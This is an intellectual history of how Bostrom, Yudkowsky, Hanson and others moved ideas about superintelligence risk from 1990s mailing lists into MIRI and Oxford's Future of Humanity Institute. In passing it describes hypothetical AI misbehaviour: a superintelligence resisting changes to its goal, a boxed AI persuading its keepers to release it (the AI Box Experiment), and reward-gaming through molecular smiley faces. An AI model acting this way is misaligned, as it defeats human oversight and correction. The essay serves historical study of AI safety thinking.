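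The two then argued about whether a rational mind could change its most basic values. Bostrom accepted that such values changed, for example at puberty, but said that nobody changed them by rational choice. On 2 March Yudkowsky asked whether somebody who grows up with New Age beliefs and becomes an agnostic has not made such a choice. He also suspected that Bostrom was using "fundamental values" to mean whatever values do not change, which would make the claim true by definition.

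Bostrom replied that belief in the healing power of crystals was a factual mistake, not a value, and that a person with better evidence would drop the belief and could still want the same things. Yudkowsky said Bostrom might be making the facts fit the theory.

Yudkowsky's objection works well for people, who rarely know which of their values are fundamental, but is weaker for a program whose makers have written down its main goal. Bostrom made this distinction four years later, when he wrote that his argument need not apply to humans, who may have no single top goal. He may have reached it through this exchange, though he did not say so.

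Bostrom also defended the possibility of disaster against members who were more relaxed than Yudkowsky. Billy Brown told the list in March that he had heard many frightening stories about the singularity and that none came close to making sense. He could not imagine a vastly powerful AI caring about its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked, "Why not?" People are made of atoms too, so an AI that wanted more atoms could be dangerous without hating anyone.

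### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for the project of building a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. He set out the project in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where he wrote that creating a mind also raised the question of whether its creation would benefit the world. The AI could be helpful, hostile or indifferent. He described the design features he thought would make it benevolent, and analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a person's.

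This was a large change for Yudkowsky, who two years earlier had wanted to leave goals out. The document's subtitle describes it as an analysis of "benevolent goal architectures". He now accepted that the character of a superintelligence depended on what its designers did, but he had not adopted all of Bostrom's position, since he still had to answer his own objection that programmers might write the goals badly.

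The change took several more years. Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The work he disowned includes *Creating Friendly AI*. In October 2001 he still thought the singularity would most likely come between 2008 and 2010, and he gave 2005 and 2020 each less than a 5 per cent chance.

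In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the Singularity Institute had failed to recognise the importance of the political process in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky answered the critique on SL4. Yudkowsky wrote mainly about how to program the AI, whereas Bostrom had already written at length about treaties and international security.

By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky thought building a Friendly AI would be very hard. On 29 December he replied to Justin Corwin, an SL4 member who had written about the economic value of AI for investors. He told Corwin that building a Friendly AI was harder than building a self-improving one, so the dangerous kind might well come first. He fondly remembered when he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now thought anyone building a Friendly AI could use only methods whose workings they understood.

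Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about whether people could predict what a transhuman intelligence would do. When Corwin wrote that any such intelligence was an absolute departure from what people could predict, Yudkowsky replied that he used to say so himself, when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. Now he would not start such an AI without a very strong prediction of its effects, though the prediction could be abstract. Bostrom had objected to Vinge's claim of unpredictability on similar grounds in 1998.

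### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

The order of events suggests that Bostrom influenced Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued in December 1998 that a superintelligence might know what was right and not care, and he was still arguing about it in March 1999. Yudkowsky had accepted a similar view by 2001. He also respected Bostrom's work.

In the message to Corwin, Yudkowsky explained, without mentioning Bostrom, why he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He thought he would have been just as wrong if members of the Extropians list had not pestered him about it. He blamed an earlier experience, when his parents and others had told him repeatedly that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and he said that defending himself against it had prepared him to make the opposite mistake about AIs.

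He told the story to show that people who argue a great deal start to care about their opponents' questions, even when those are the wrong questions. If he was right, the list could have made him more stubborn. Its arguments may still have had an effect, because someone can resist an objection in public and come back to it a year later.

In his 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky gave a different kind of explanation for this change. He wrote that he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection and, with only two examples, saw them as opposites. When he added a third, a device he had invented for a story, he noticed that each was an "optimization process", something that pushes the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes.

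Thinking of intelligence this way removes the reason to expect it to be good. Natural selection produces eyes and wings, which are extremely unlikely arrangements of matter, but has no morals. If a superintelligence is a much more powerful process of the same general kind, its power does not determine which outcomes it produces.

People often remember their own changes of mind as neater than they were, and these two accounts date from several years later. They suggest that Yudkowsky did not remember losing an argument to Bostrom, but Bostrom's objections may still have led him to look for a different theory.

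### How Bostrom presented the paper on existential risks

Bostrom's fullest early treatment of the danger was *Existential Risks*. He presented a first version in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates. On 12 May he sent the Extropians list links to what he called a "presentable version", signing as a member of Yale's philosophy department. He planned to give the paper again at the TransVision conference in Berlin.

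A nanotechnology group was the first to hear the paper from which Beard and Torres date an academic field, and members of the Extropians list could read it next. It was published in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the WTA's *Journal of Transhumanism*. The paper did not come out of Oxford; according to Oxford's own record of the article, Bostrom was still at Yale then.

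Bostrom addressed his warning to people who already favoured the technology, which counts against Gleiberman's suggestion that transhumanists talked about danger to reassure outsiders. He may also have seen how a concern with safety would look to the public, but the public became his audience only later.

He revised the text between the two dates. In May 2001 the abstract began with nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The published abstract also mentions "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust", and it changes "disastrously wrong" to "terminally wrong". People unfamiliar with transhumanism already took nuclear war seriously, so the new opening would have been easier for them to accept.

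### The four classes of existential risk

Bostrom first rated how bad a risk is by its scope, which can be personal, local or global, and its intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. He then sorted existential risks by their outcome, using "posthuman" for beings with much greater mental and physical capacities than people have now.

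| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | A fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, ends Earth-originating intelligent life | Someone releases nanomachines that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Humans live on, but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses after using up the easily mined coal and oil it would need to recover |
| Shriek | Posthumans exist, but achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind makes itself far more intelligent than everybody else and imposes its preferences |
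| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses almost everything people value | Competition favours minds that never do anything for its own sake |

Only the first class requires extinction.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among both the bangs and the shrieks. A badly programmed superintelligence could kill everyone, or take over and carry out its faulty goals. A small group could also choose the goals of the first superintelligence and use it to rule the world. But Bostrom thought the version common in the press, a conventional war between people and robots of about human ability, was very unlikely. He warned more generally of a "good-story bias". Films show heroes defeating monsters and almost never show humanity dying out without warning, so people may find such an extinction less plausible than it is.

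Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, and meant the order as a starting point for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered virus. Like Yudkowsky in *The Plan to Singularity*, he was thus more afraid of nanotechnology than of AI.

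Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He relied mainly on looking at the technologies one by one. They were new, so the species' past survival did not show that people could survive them. He did not base his estimate on the doomsday argument. He wrote that it might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it did not hold in humanity's case.

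Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to choose whatever makes it most likely that humanity avoids existential disaster. He contrasted this with judging each action by its worst possible result. Under that rule, he argued, people might as well just enjoy themselves, because no action can reduce the chance of extinction to zero and so the worst result is always the same.

### Whom Bostrom thanked and cited

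Bostrom thanked 13 people by name for comments, including Hanson, John Leslie and Brian Atkins. Atkins had co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, who is not in the acknowledgements. The paper also benefited from conversations with Peter Singer and with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up some dangerous lines of research.

Bostrom's references show more clearly what he took from the lists. Hanson wrote, co-wrote or edited eight of the 104, including the Great Filter essay, the 1998 debate on Vinge, and a paper on what might happen if colonists competed to spread through space as fast as possible. Bostrom used that scenario as a second example of a whimper. He cited Hanson's articles in *Extropy* and its online successor alongside papers from *Science* and *Nature*.

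Bostrom's references include a single entry for Yudkowsky, an early version of his work on Friendly AI. Bostrom cited it twice, both times when discussing AI. He referred readers to it for further analysis of how a superintelligence might go wrong, and cited it again in the appendix, where he named "a friendly superintelligence" as one possible form of a singleton. By 2002 he was therefore using both Yudkowsky's analysis and his vocabulary.

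### Did Bostrom get his example from Yudkowsky?

Bostrom illustrated the danger of badly programmed superintelligence with a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and in the process kills the person who asked. Beard and Torres quote this passage and describe Bostrom as "echoing ideas from Yudkowsky".

Part of the passage certainly predates any influence from Friendly AI. Bostrom's park-bench example and his admission that a mistake in choosing values might be fatal both date from 1998, when Yudkowsky rejected his approach. If either man was echoing the other on whether values could go permanently wrong, Yudkowsky was echoing Bostrom.

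After 1998, Bostrom changed his account of how the mistake might happen. He had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a machine whose goal was park benches. In the 2002 paper, the makers have an ordinary reason for building the machine, which is that they want an answer that would be useful to people. But the machine puts the answer above everything else. In Bostrom's terms, the makers have mistakenly raised a "subgoal" to the status of a "supergoal", when it matters only because it serves something else.

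Yudkowsky was using the words "subgoal" and "supergoal" on the Extropians list by March 2000, though for a different purpose. He wrote that even simple planning programs could avoid the error of pursuing a subgoal that interferes with a supergoal, so no advanced mind would make it. He was probably right, but Bostrom's machine does not make that error. If its supergoal really is to find the answer, turning planets into computers is good planning, and the fault lies with the people who set the goal.

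Beard and Torres are therefore probably right about the example. Bostrom referred his readers to Yudkowsky's text at exactly that point, which is close to an acknowledgement. Their remark would mislead a reader who took it to mean that Bostrom learned from Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could have bad goals. The borrowing is also hard to date precisely. Bostrom kept revising the paper after the Palo Alto talk, and added a note after the September 2001 attacks, so the example may not have been in the first version.

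### Speed and safety in *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom put numbers behind the preference for safety over speed that he had expressed to Yudkowsky in December 1998. According to Beard and Torres, he supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has 10^13 stars, and that the surroundings of an average star could support 10^10 people. That gives

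10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 people

in each century. If computers could run human minds, he put the figure at 10^38.

The estimate had a source outside the lists. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who commented on the existential risks paper and had written with Bostrom on cosmology, had calculated that each century of delay in settling the galaxy would mean the loss of about 10^46 lives. Beard and Torres write that Bostrom built on this idea. He turned an argument for hurrying into one for safety, since extinction would lose far more lives than any delay.

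The conclusion also depends on the moral premise that creating more happy people makes the world better, which not even all utilitarians accept. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that they favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Someone who agreed with him could still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people now alive, but would not count the 10^23 future people in the calculation.

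### Why Bostrom still wanted superintelligence soon

Bostrom put safety above speed, but he did not want to slow AI down. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) cited his 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and books by Kurzweil and Moravec for the view that superintelligence had a substantial chance of arriving within a few decades. Computers were getting faster, and researchers were getting better at imitating the brain's methods. He expected the last stage, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, to take perhaps days rather than years.

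He thought somebody would build a superintelligence sooner or later, so people would have to face that risk whatever they did. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both, because it would give them little protection from a superintelligence.

Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. With nanotechnology first, the chance of a disaster is

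1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28 per cent.

With superintelligence first, it is only 20 per cent, provided that the superintelligence removes the other risk completely. But suppose that waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 5 per cent. Then nanotechnology first gives

1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 14.5 per cent,

and waiting is safer. Bostrom's conclusion depends on how much people could learn during the delay. He covered this with a condition, writing that they should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

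Yudkowsky had proposed nearly the same strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. Either man could have taken the idea from the other or worked it out from Drexler's warnings, which both knew. The similarity shows that in 2003 Bostrom was still far from seeing AI as the main danger.

### Friendliness in Bostrom's paper of 2003

The clearest sign of what Bostrom had learned from Yudkowsky is in the same paper, where he wrote that a superintelligence's "top goal should be friendliness" and cited *Creating Friendly AI*. He wanted all humans, and probably many animals, to get a significant share of the benefits. He thought the exact shares mattered less, since even a tiny part of what a superintelligence could produce would be enough to give each of them a very long and very good life.

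Bostrom then answered Yudkowsky's old claim that a superintelligence would discard the goals people gave it. He argued that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. In the same way, a mind that wants X above all will see that changing its goal to Y would make X less likely, so it will not make the change. The argument holds only if the mind has a definite top goal. Bostrom took this as a reason to build it with one, whereas Yudkowsky had advised the opposite in 1999.

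Bostrom also wrote that a superintelligence could be better than people at ethics, to the extent that ethical questions have answers that reasoning can find. This idea had once been Yudkowsky's reason to hurry. For Bostrom, it meant that the makers of a superintelligence would not have to define everything in advance. They could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This is close to Yudkowsky's "collective volition" of 2004. It also continues Bostrom's message of 7 December 1998, in which he wrote that a superintelligence would be able to work out people's moral system and how they meant it to apply.

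Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text connection to the outside, might persuade its keepers to release it. Vinge had made this argument in 1993, but Bostrom added that there was now "some preliminary experimental evidence" and cited Yudkowsky's AI Box Experiment. In this 2002 test, Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out. Although a few conversations between people prove little about a superintelligence, the citation shows that Bostrom was following Yudkowsky's work and thought it worth citing at an academic conference.

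By this time the two men's ideas about AI had become hard to separate. Bostrom had contributed the claim that an AI's goals can be arbitrary and can last. Yudkowsky had named the alternative "Friendly AI" and had done much of the analysis of how designers might fail.

### Who thought of the paperclips

Bostrom's 2003 paper twice used the example that made this danger famous, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He first used it to show that an AI need not have human motives, and said that such a machine would resist any attempt to change its goal. Later he described well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals and so create a machine that turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

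Journalists have usually credited Bostrom with the paperclip thought experiment. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, wrote that he created it. But on 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have no admirable qualities, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom's paper was for a conference in Germany that began on 28 July that year, and it was on his website by 5 August.

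Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known use of the example, by more than four months. That is good evidence that he published it first, but weaker evidence that he invented it. Conference papers are usually due months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. He and Yudkowsky were also working on the second edition of the WTA's FAQ that year, and either could have used the example in a private email. Neither the paper nor the message gives a source for it.

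Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message with a fuller version, in which the AI makes molecules shaped like paperclips. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, and nobody seems to have claimed the money. According to the edit history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* page, editors replaced a credit to Bostrom with one to conversations between the two men "circa 2003". The page now credits Yudkowsky.

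The earliest surviving use of the paperclip example is Yudkowsky's, and he was more likely than not the first to use it. But the idea it illustrates is Bostrom's, who had made the point with park benches almost five years earlier, when Yudkowsky still thought that a superintelligence would give up such a goal.

People also disagree about what the example means. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers think of an AI that somebody has told to make paperclips. Researchers now call this a failure of outer alignment, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has said he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people give the AI some other goal, but it ends up with one that looks completely arbitrary to them.

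Bostrom's 2003 text fits outer alignment better, because the programmers in it make their mistake when designing the goal system. Yudkowsky's sentence of March 2003 fits either reading. So does a message from February 2004, in which he was explaining to Keith Henson, another SL4 member, that an AI could learn everything about making paperclips without changing its goal. Henson suggested that the AI might start to think about what paperclips were for, switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers and finally reconsider whether to hold papers together at all. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was assuming, as Yudkowsky had in 1998, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would question a pointless goal.

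The message to Corwin in December 2004 is better evidence for Yudkowsky's later account. Corwin wanted to tell investors what AI was likely to do for them. Yudkowsky replied that it would probably turn the solar system into paperclips. He expected this even though the people in Corwin's plan wanted a profit, because they had not worked out how to give an AI any particular goal.

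## What passed from the lists into the institutions, 2000–2009 and after

By the end of 2004, Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed on much of how an AI could go wrong, but Yudkowsky was at the Singularity Institute in the United States and Bostrom was on a temporary fellowship at Oxford. If a single network connected the lists to the later institutions, its members should have founded both institutes, filled many of the first jobs and kept working together.

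### Who founded the Singularity Institute

In September 1999, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians list how people set up an institute, but told members not to take the question as a promise. Ten months later he started one with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who married Atkins around then. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000.

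All three founders came from the Extropians list. That September, in *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the list that she had subscribed since the end of 1998, had met her husband there, and had moved from Germany to the United States in July. She had posted only a few times, under her maiden name, and called herself a "lurker", someone who reads a list without writing to it. She would barely show up in a count of replies in the archive, although she co-founded the first institute to come out of the list.

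The leading Extropians do not seem to have planned the Singularity Institute. Vita-More, who sat on the Extropy Institute's advisory council, had to ask whether the new institute would do research on the coming singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000), in *Simplify! A modest proposal*, added that John Smart, who ran the website Singularity Watch, was handling other work such as conferences and spreading the idea.

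It is harder to say how many of the early staff came from the lists. Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in 2002, Tyler Emerson executive director in March 2004 and Michael Anissimov advocacy director a month later. Goertzel became director of research in 2007, and Michael Vassar became president in 2009. Of these five, only Goertzel has a clear connection with the Extropians of the 1990s. Some of the others may have come through SL4, where Yudkowsky recruited. In April 2003 he told its members that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers".

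Yudkowsky had looked beyond the Extropians from the start. In his 1999 invitation to the Singularitarian list, he asked readers to forward the message to any friend who would be a valuable member but was not on the Extropians list.

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to Timelines. Within a year Peter Thiel, a technology investor, was matching donations up to $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006, and the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University that May. The Bay Area gave the institute money and an audience, but people who had met by email had founded it in Georgia, and it did not grow out of the Extropians who had been holding parties in the Bay Area since 1994.

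The institute kept its ties with other transhumanists after the move. It sponsored the WTA's 2004 TransVision conference and the 2005 one in Caracas. This is modest evidence that Yudkowsky's circle and Bostrom's association were not entirely separate.

Even the institute, whose founders had all come from the list, gave up its original plan. Until 2006 it told the US tax authorities that it existed to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It added the aim of building a research community in 2007, and of improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology in 2010. By 2013, when it took the name MIRI, its first aim was research to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

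### James Martin's gift to Oxford

FHI's money came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025) reports that Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to a story told at FHI, he won Martin over at a dinner. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point.

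In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. FHI's share was enough to employ a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) puts the institute's income from this source at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, which is less than 2 per cent of the gift and under £190,000 a year.

Only Bostrom in this chain had come from the lists. They may have helped him indirectly, since he had spent years there developing the ideas he later explained to Martin. But Martin could have read those ideas in Bostrom's published papers.

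In his history of FHI, Sandberg credits Martin, the Oxford school that bore his name, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with FHI. He does not mention the Extropians when explaining how the institute came about. The omission is weak evidence that the lists were unimportant, because Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. An Oxford institute also had reason to emphasise its academic connections.

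### The first researchers at FHI

A panel from the philosophy faculty interviewed Sandberg in July 2005. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had just finished an exhibition that explained the brain to the public. He told the panel about neuroscience and persuaded them that he could design websites. He started work in January 2006. The next three researchers joined before the end of that year, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

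| Researcher | Joined | Work at FHI | Known from the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2005 | Director | Yes |
| Anders Sandberg | January 2006 | Human enhancement and neuroscience | Yes |
| Rebecca Roache | 2006 | Ethics of human enhancement | No |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | December 2006 | Ethics and decisions under uncertainty | No |
| Nicholas Shackel | December 2006 | Theoretical ethics | No |

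Two of these five people came from the lists and three from academic philosophy, though Bostrom had a background in both. Ough and Sandberg count only three researchers besides the director in the early years, perhaps because they counted only salaried staff or used a different date. On either count, Sandberg was the only Extropian Bostrom hired at first. Toby Ord, another early choice, was an Oxford philosopher who had already written a paper with Bostrom. Hanson had the title of research associate at FHI but worked as an economist at George Mason University in Virginia.

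The Future of Humanity Institute also recruited publicly. In about 2007 it advertised a research fellowship on an academic philosophy list, with a contract until June 2009 and a salary starting at £25,889. Applicants could come from any discipline relevant to the institute's mission. The advertisement suggests that the institute was open to hiring people it didn't already know, though universities often require public advertising.

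The Extropians continued to hear about jobs at FHI. *Oxford* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2012), an advertisement for a research fellowship on machine superintelligence, was forwarded to the Extropians' successor list. Logicians received notice of the same post, the University of Oxford's *Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on Machine Superintelligence*, through a separate list. Ten years after FHI opened, Sandberg (2015) was still sending vacancies to the Extropians in *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*, though by then they were one audience among several.

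Drexler arrived at FHI much later than some accounts suggest. Ough calls him an Extropian and an "early hire", but Sandberg dates his arrival to 2011. Oxford Martin School's *Inaugural Lecture* (2011) announces his first public lecture at Oxford for 10 November that year and describes him as an academic visitor. FHI had already existed for six years, so his presence there is weak evidence of how it began.

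Drexler's work there also shows that veterans of the 1990s lists did not all bring the same ideas with them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised researchers for assuming that an advanced AI would be a single agent with goals of its own. He thought companies would more naturally develop many separate AI services, which could provide most of the benefits with less of the danger. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had discussed for years what goals a single superintelligence should have, but Drexler doubted that anyone needed to build one.

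### Enhancement first, AI later

FHI's first major project was about human enhancement, not AI. The European Union funded the Oxford researchers from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics of improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. At FHI's opening Bostrom had named three subjects: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying large questions. Much of the early work was on enhancement, partly because it had a grant. Sandberg recalls that researchers sometimes had to choose less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". They also needed to publish papers that other academics would recognise as normal research. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers.

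This work carried on the WTA's aim of making transhumanism a respectable academic subject. But Savulescu and the Uehiro Centre had their own interest in enhancement, and Glover had written about it in 1984, so the topic alone does not prove that FHI inherited its programme from the lists.

Two narrower subjects can be traced more clearly to the 1990s. One is whole brain emulation, a technical name for uploading. Hanson wrote about uploading in *Extropy* in 1994, and in 1998 Bostrom used it in his argument for a very fast singularity. FHI held a two-day workshop on the subject in May 2007, after which Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a "roadmap" of the advances in scanning, computing and neuroscience that emulation would require. FHI held another workshop on it in 2023 with the Foresight Institute, Drexler's old organisation.

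The other subject is the Great Filter, which Hanson proposed in the 1990s to explain why we see no other civilisations. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that scientists know too little about the origins of life and intelligence to be surprised by an empty universe, even if they make optimistic guesses. If so, the absence of visible civilisations is weaker evidence that some disaster lies ahead.

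AI became a main subject at FHI only around 2011. Sandberg writes that FHI's members had been discussing its dangers for many years, and he cites Bostrom's 1997 essay on predictions as evidence. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically about AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just founded the AI company DeepMind, was among the speakers. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

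Ough connects this change with progress in machine learning in the early 2010s. That progress probably helped, but Bostrom had started the book before most of it happened and already had an argument from the 1990s. The lists may have prepared him to write about AI, but money and events are a better explanation for why his institute waited five years to concentrate on it.

### An argument over smiley faces

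Yudkowsky entered academic publishing through a book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote two chapters for it in 2005, one on the biases that distort people's judgement of disasters and one on AI. SL4 members were discussing the drafts by June 2006.

Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2003, objected to Yudkowsky's chapter on AI because it used one of his ideas as an example of a fatal mistake. He sent his reply to SL4 and copied it to the WTA's discussion list, the Extropians' list and a list about AGI (Hibbard 2006, *Two draft papers*). Six years after Yudkowsky had started his institute, subscribers to all these lists could still follow the dispute.

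Hibbard proposed in 2001 that engineers build an AI to recognise happy human faces, voices and body language, and reward it for producing them. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might earn its reward by making tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd, arguing that a machine intelligent enough to rule the world would be able to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. He gave an example. Suppose that engineers show an AI three human smiles, which they label as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, which they label as bad. At least two rules fit all fifteen pictures:

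- Human smiles are good.
- Anything shaped like a smile is good.

Later the AI comes across both human smiles and smiley faces. It can easily see that they differ, but it cannot learn from the new pictures which rule the engineers had in mind. A more powerful AI could apply either rule more accurately, so more intelligence does not solve the problem.

Hibbard had already changed his proposal in 2004, suggesting that an AI should keep learning what counts as human happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. Yudkowsky thought this would fail in the same way, because the AI could make tiny speakers that played "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on agreement about what words mean. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, and he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn to agree with them.

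Hibbard was right that a very capable AI would probably know what people meant, but, as Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998, knowing this would not make the AI act on it. Hibbard needed a reward that would make the AI care about what people meant, and "agreement" is as easy to misinterpret as "happiness".

The exchange affected the book's text. Yudkowsky refused to replace the 2001 passage, which he thought was clearer to academic readers, but offered a footnote with a link to Hibbard's rebuttal. List members were informally reviewing an academic book, and its co-editor and one of its contributors had met on the lists.

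Yudkowsky's chapters were a small part of that book, which also covered asteroids, nuclear war and totalitarian government. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on the same subject. He and Bostrom later wrote a handbook chapter, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence".

### Overcoming Bias

Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people could think more accurately, on 20 November 2006 with support from FHI. An early version of the page lists 21 contributors, according to Timelines. At least six of them had taken part in the Extropians' 1998 debate on the singularity: Bostrom, Finney, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Sandberg and Yudkowsky.

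The remaining names come from a wider circle. Roache and Shackel worked at FHI. Eric Zitzewitz was connected to Hanson professionally through a shared interest in prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Much of Overcoming Bias could fairly be described as academics blogging about bias, and a reader who knew nothing of the Extropians could have taken the whole blog for that.

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog to resume their dispute about how fast an AI could improve itself, and they later republished the posts as a book. Hanson began the exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

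Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968, long before most people had heard of them. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few important ones. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AIs to do better.

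Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had not done enough to improve people's ability to make better tools. A mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the designer. He proposed adding this feedback, which he called "recursivity", to Hanson's list of reasons why one competitor might get far ahead of the rest. He had relied on the same point against Hanson in 1998.

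Hanson and Yudkowsky took each other's arguments seriously, but after ten years of acquaintance they still misunderstood each other's terms. Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that would let one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he had never used the word that way. He said a mind could be more powerful than all others and still be friendly, as long as it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson apologised, reworded the sentence and added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list.

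They did not reach agreement, and they debated the question again in person in 2011. They did agree on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, and Hanson celebrated this in a post called "We Agree: Get Froze". Cryonics had been popular among the Extropians, so both men kept a transhumanist commitment while they disagreed about AI.

### The launch of LessWrong

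Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material. FHI lent its name as sponsor but contributed little else. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, called the site "effectively 'owned'" by Yudkowsky.

The plan behind his posts went back to SL4. In his April 2003 message asking for programmers, Yudkowsky also said he hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality, which might attract the right people. Six years later the Singularity Institute described LessWrong as a key place for recruitment and reported that many people in its new visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute there.

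LessWrong both continued the lists and replaced them. Its founder, Yudkowsky, had learned to argue in public on the Extropians list, and some old members followed him to the new site. Dai, who had been on both lists, told readers of another list in March 2010 that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. He liked that readers could vote on posts and comments. But most newcomers had never subscribed to the Extropians list and were introduced to the subject by Yudkowsky's essays.

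### A lasting group or convenient partners

One explanation for these joint ventures is that the lists created a lasting group that continued under new names. Another is that people who already knew of one another chose to cooperate once they had money and a topic.

The Singularity Institute fits the first explanation. Its founders met on the Extropians list, drew its purpose directly from their discussions there, and started it years before Thiel gave any money.

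FHI fits the second explanation better. Martin's money paid for the jobs, and Bostrom filled most of them with people from outside the lists. The joint book, the blog and LessWrong all appeared after FHI had funds and an office. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked on the WTA's FAQ without it.

The lists helped Yudkowsky the most. Sandberg had a doctorate and Hanson was a professor, so Bostrom could have met either of them through universities. Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, and he probably would not have got two chapters into an academic book if Bostrom, one of its editors, had not been arguing with him since 1998.

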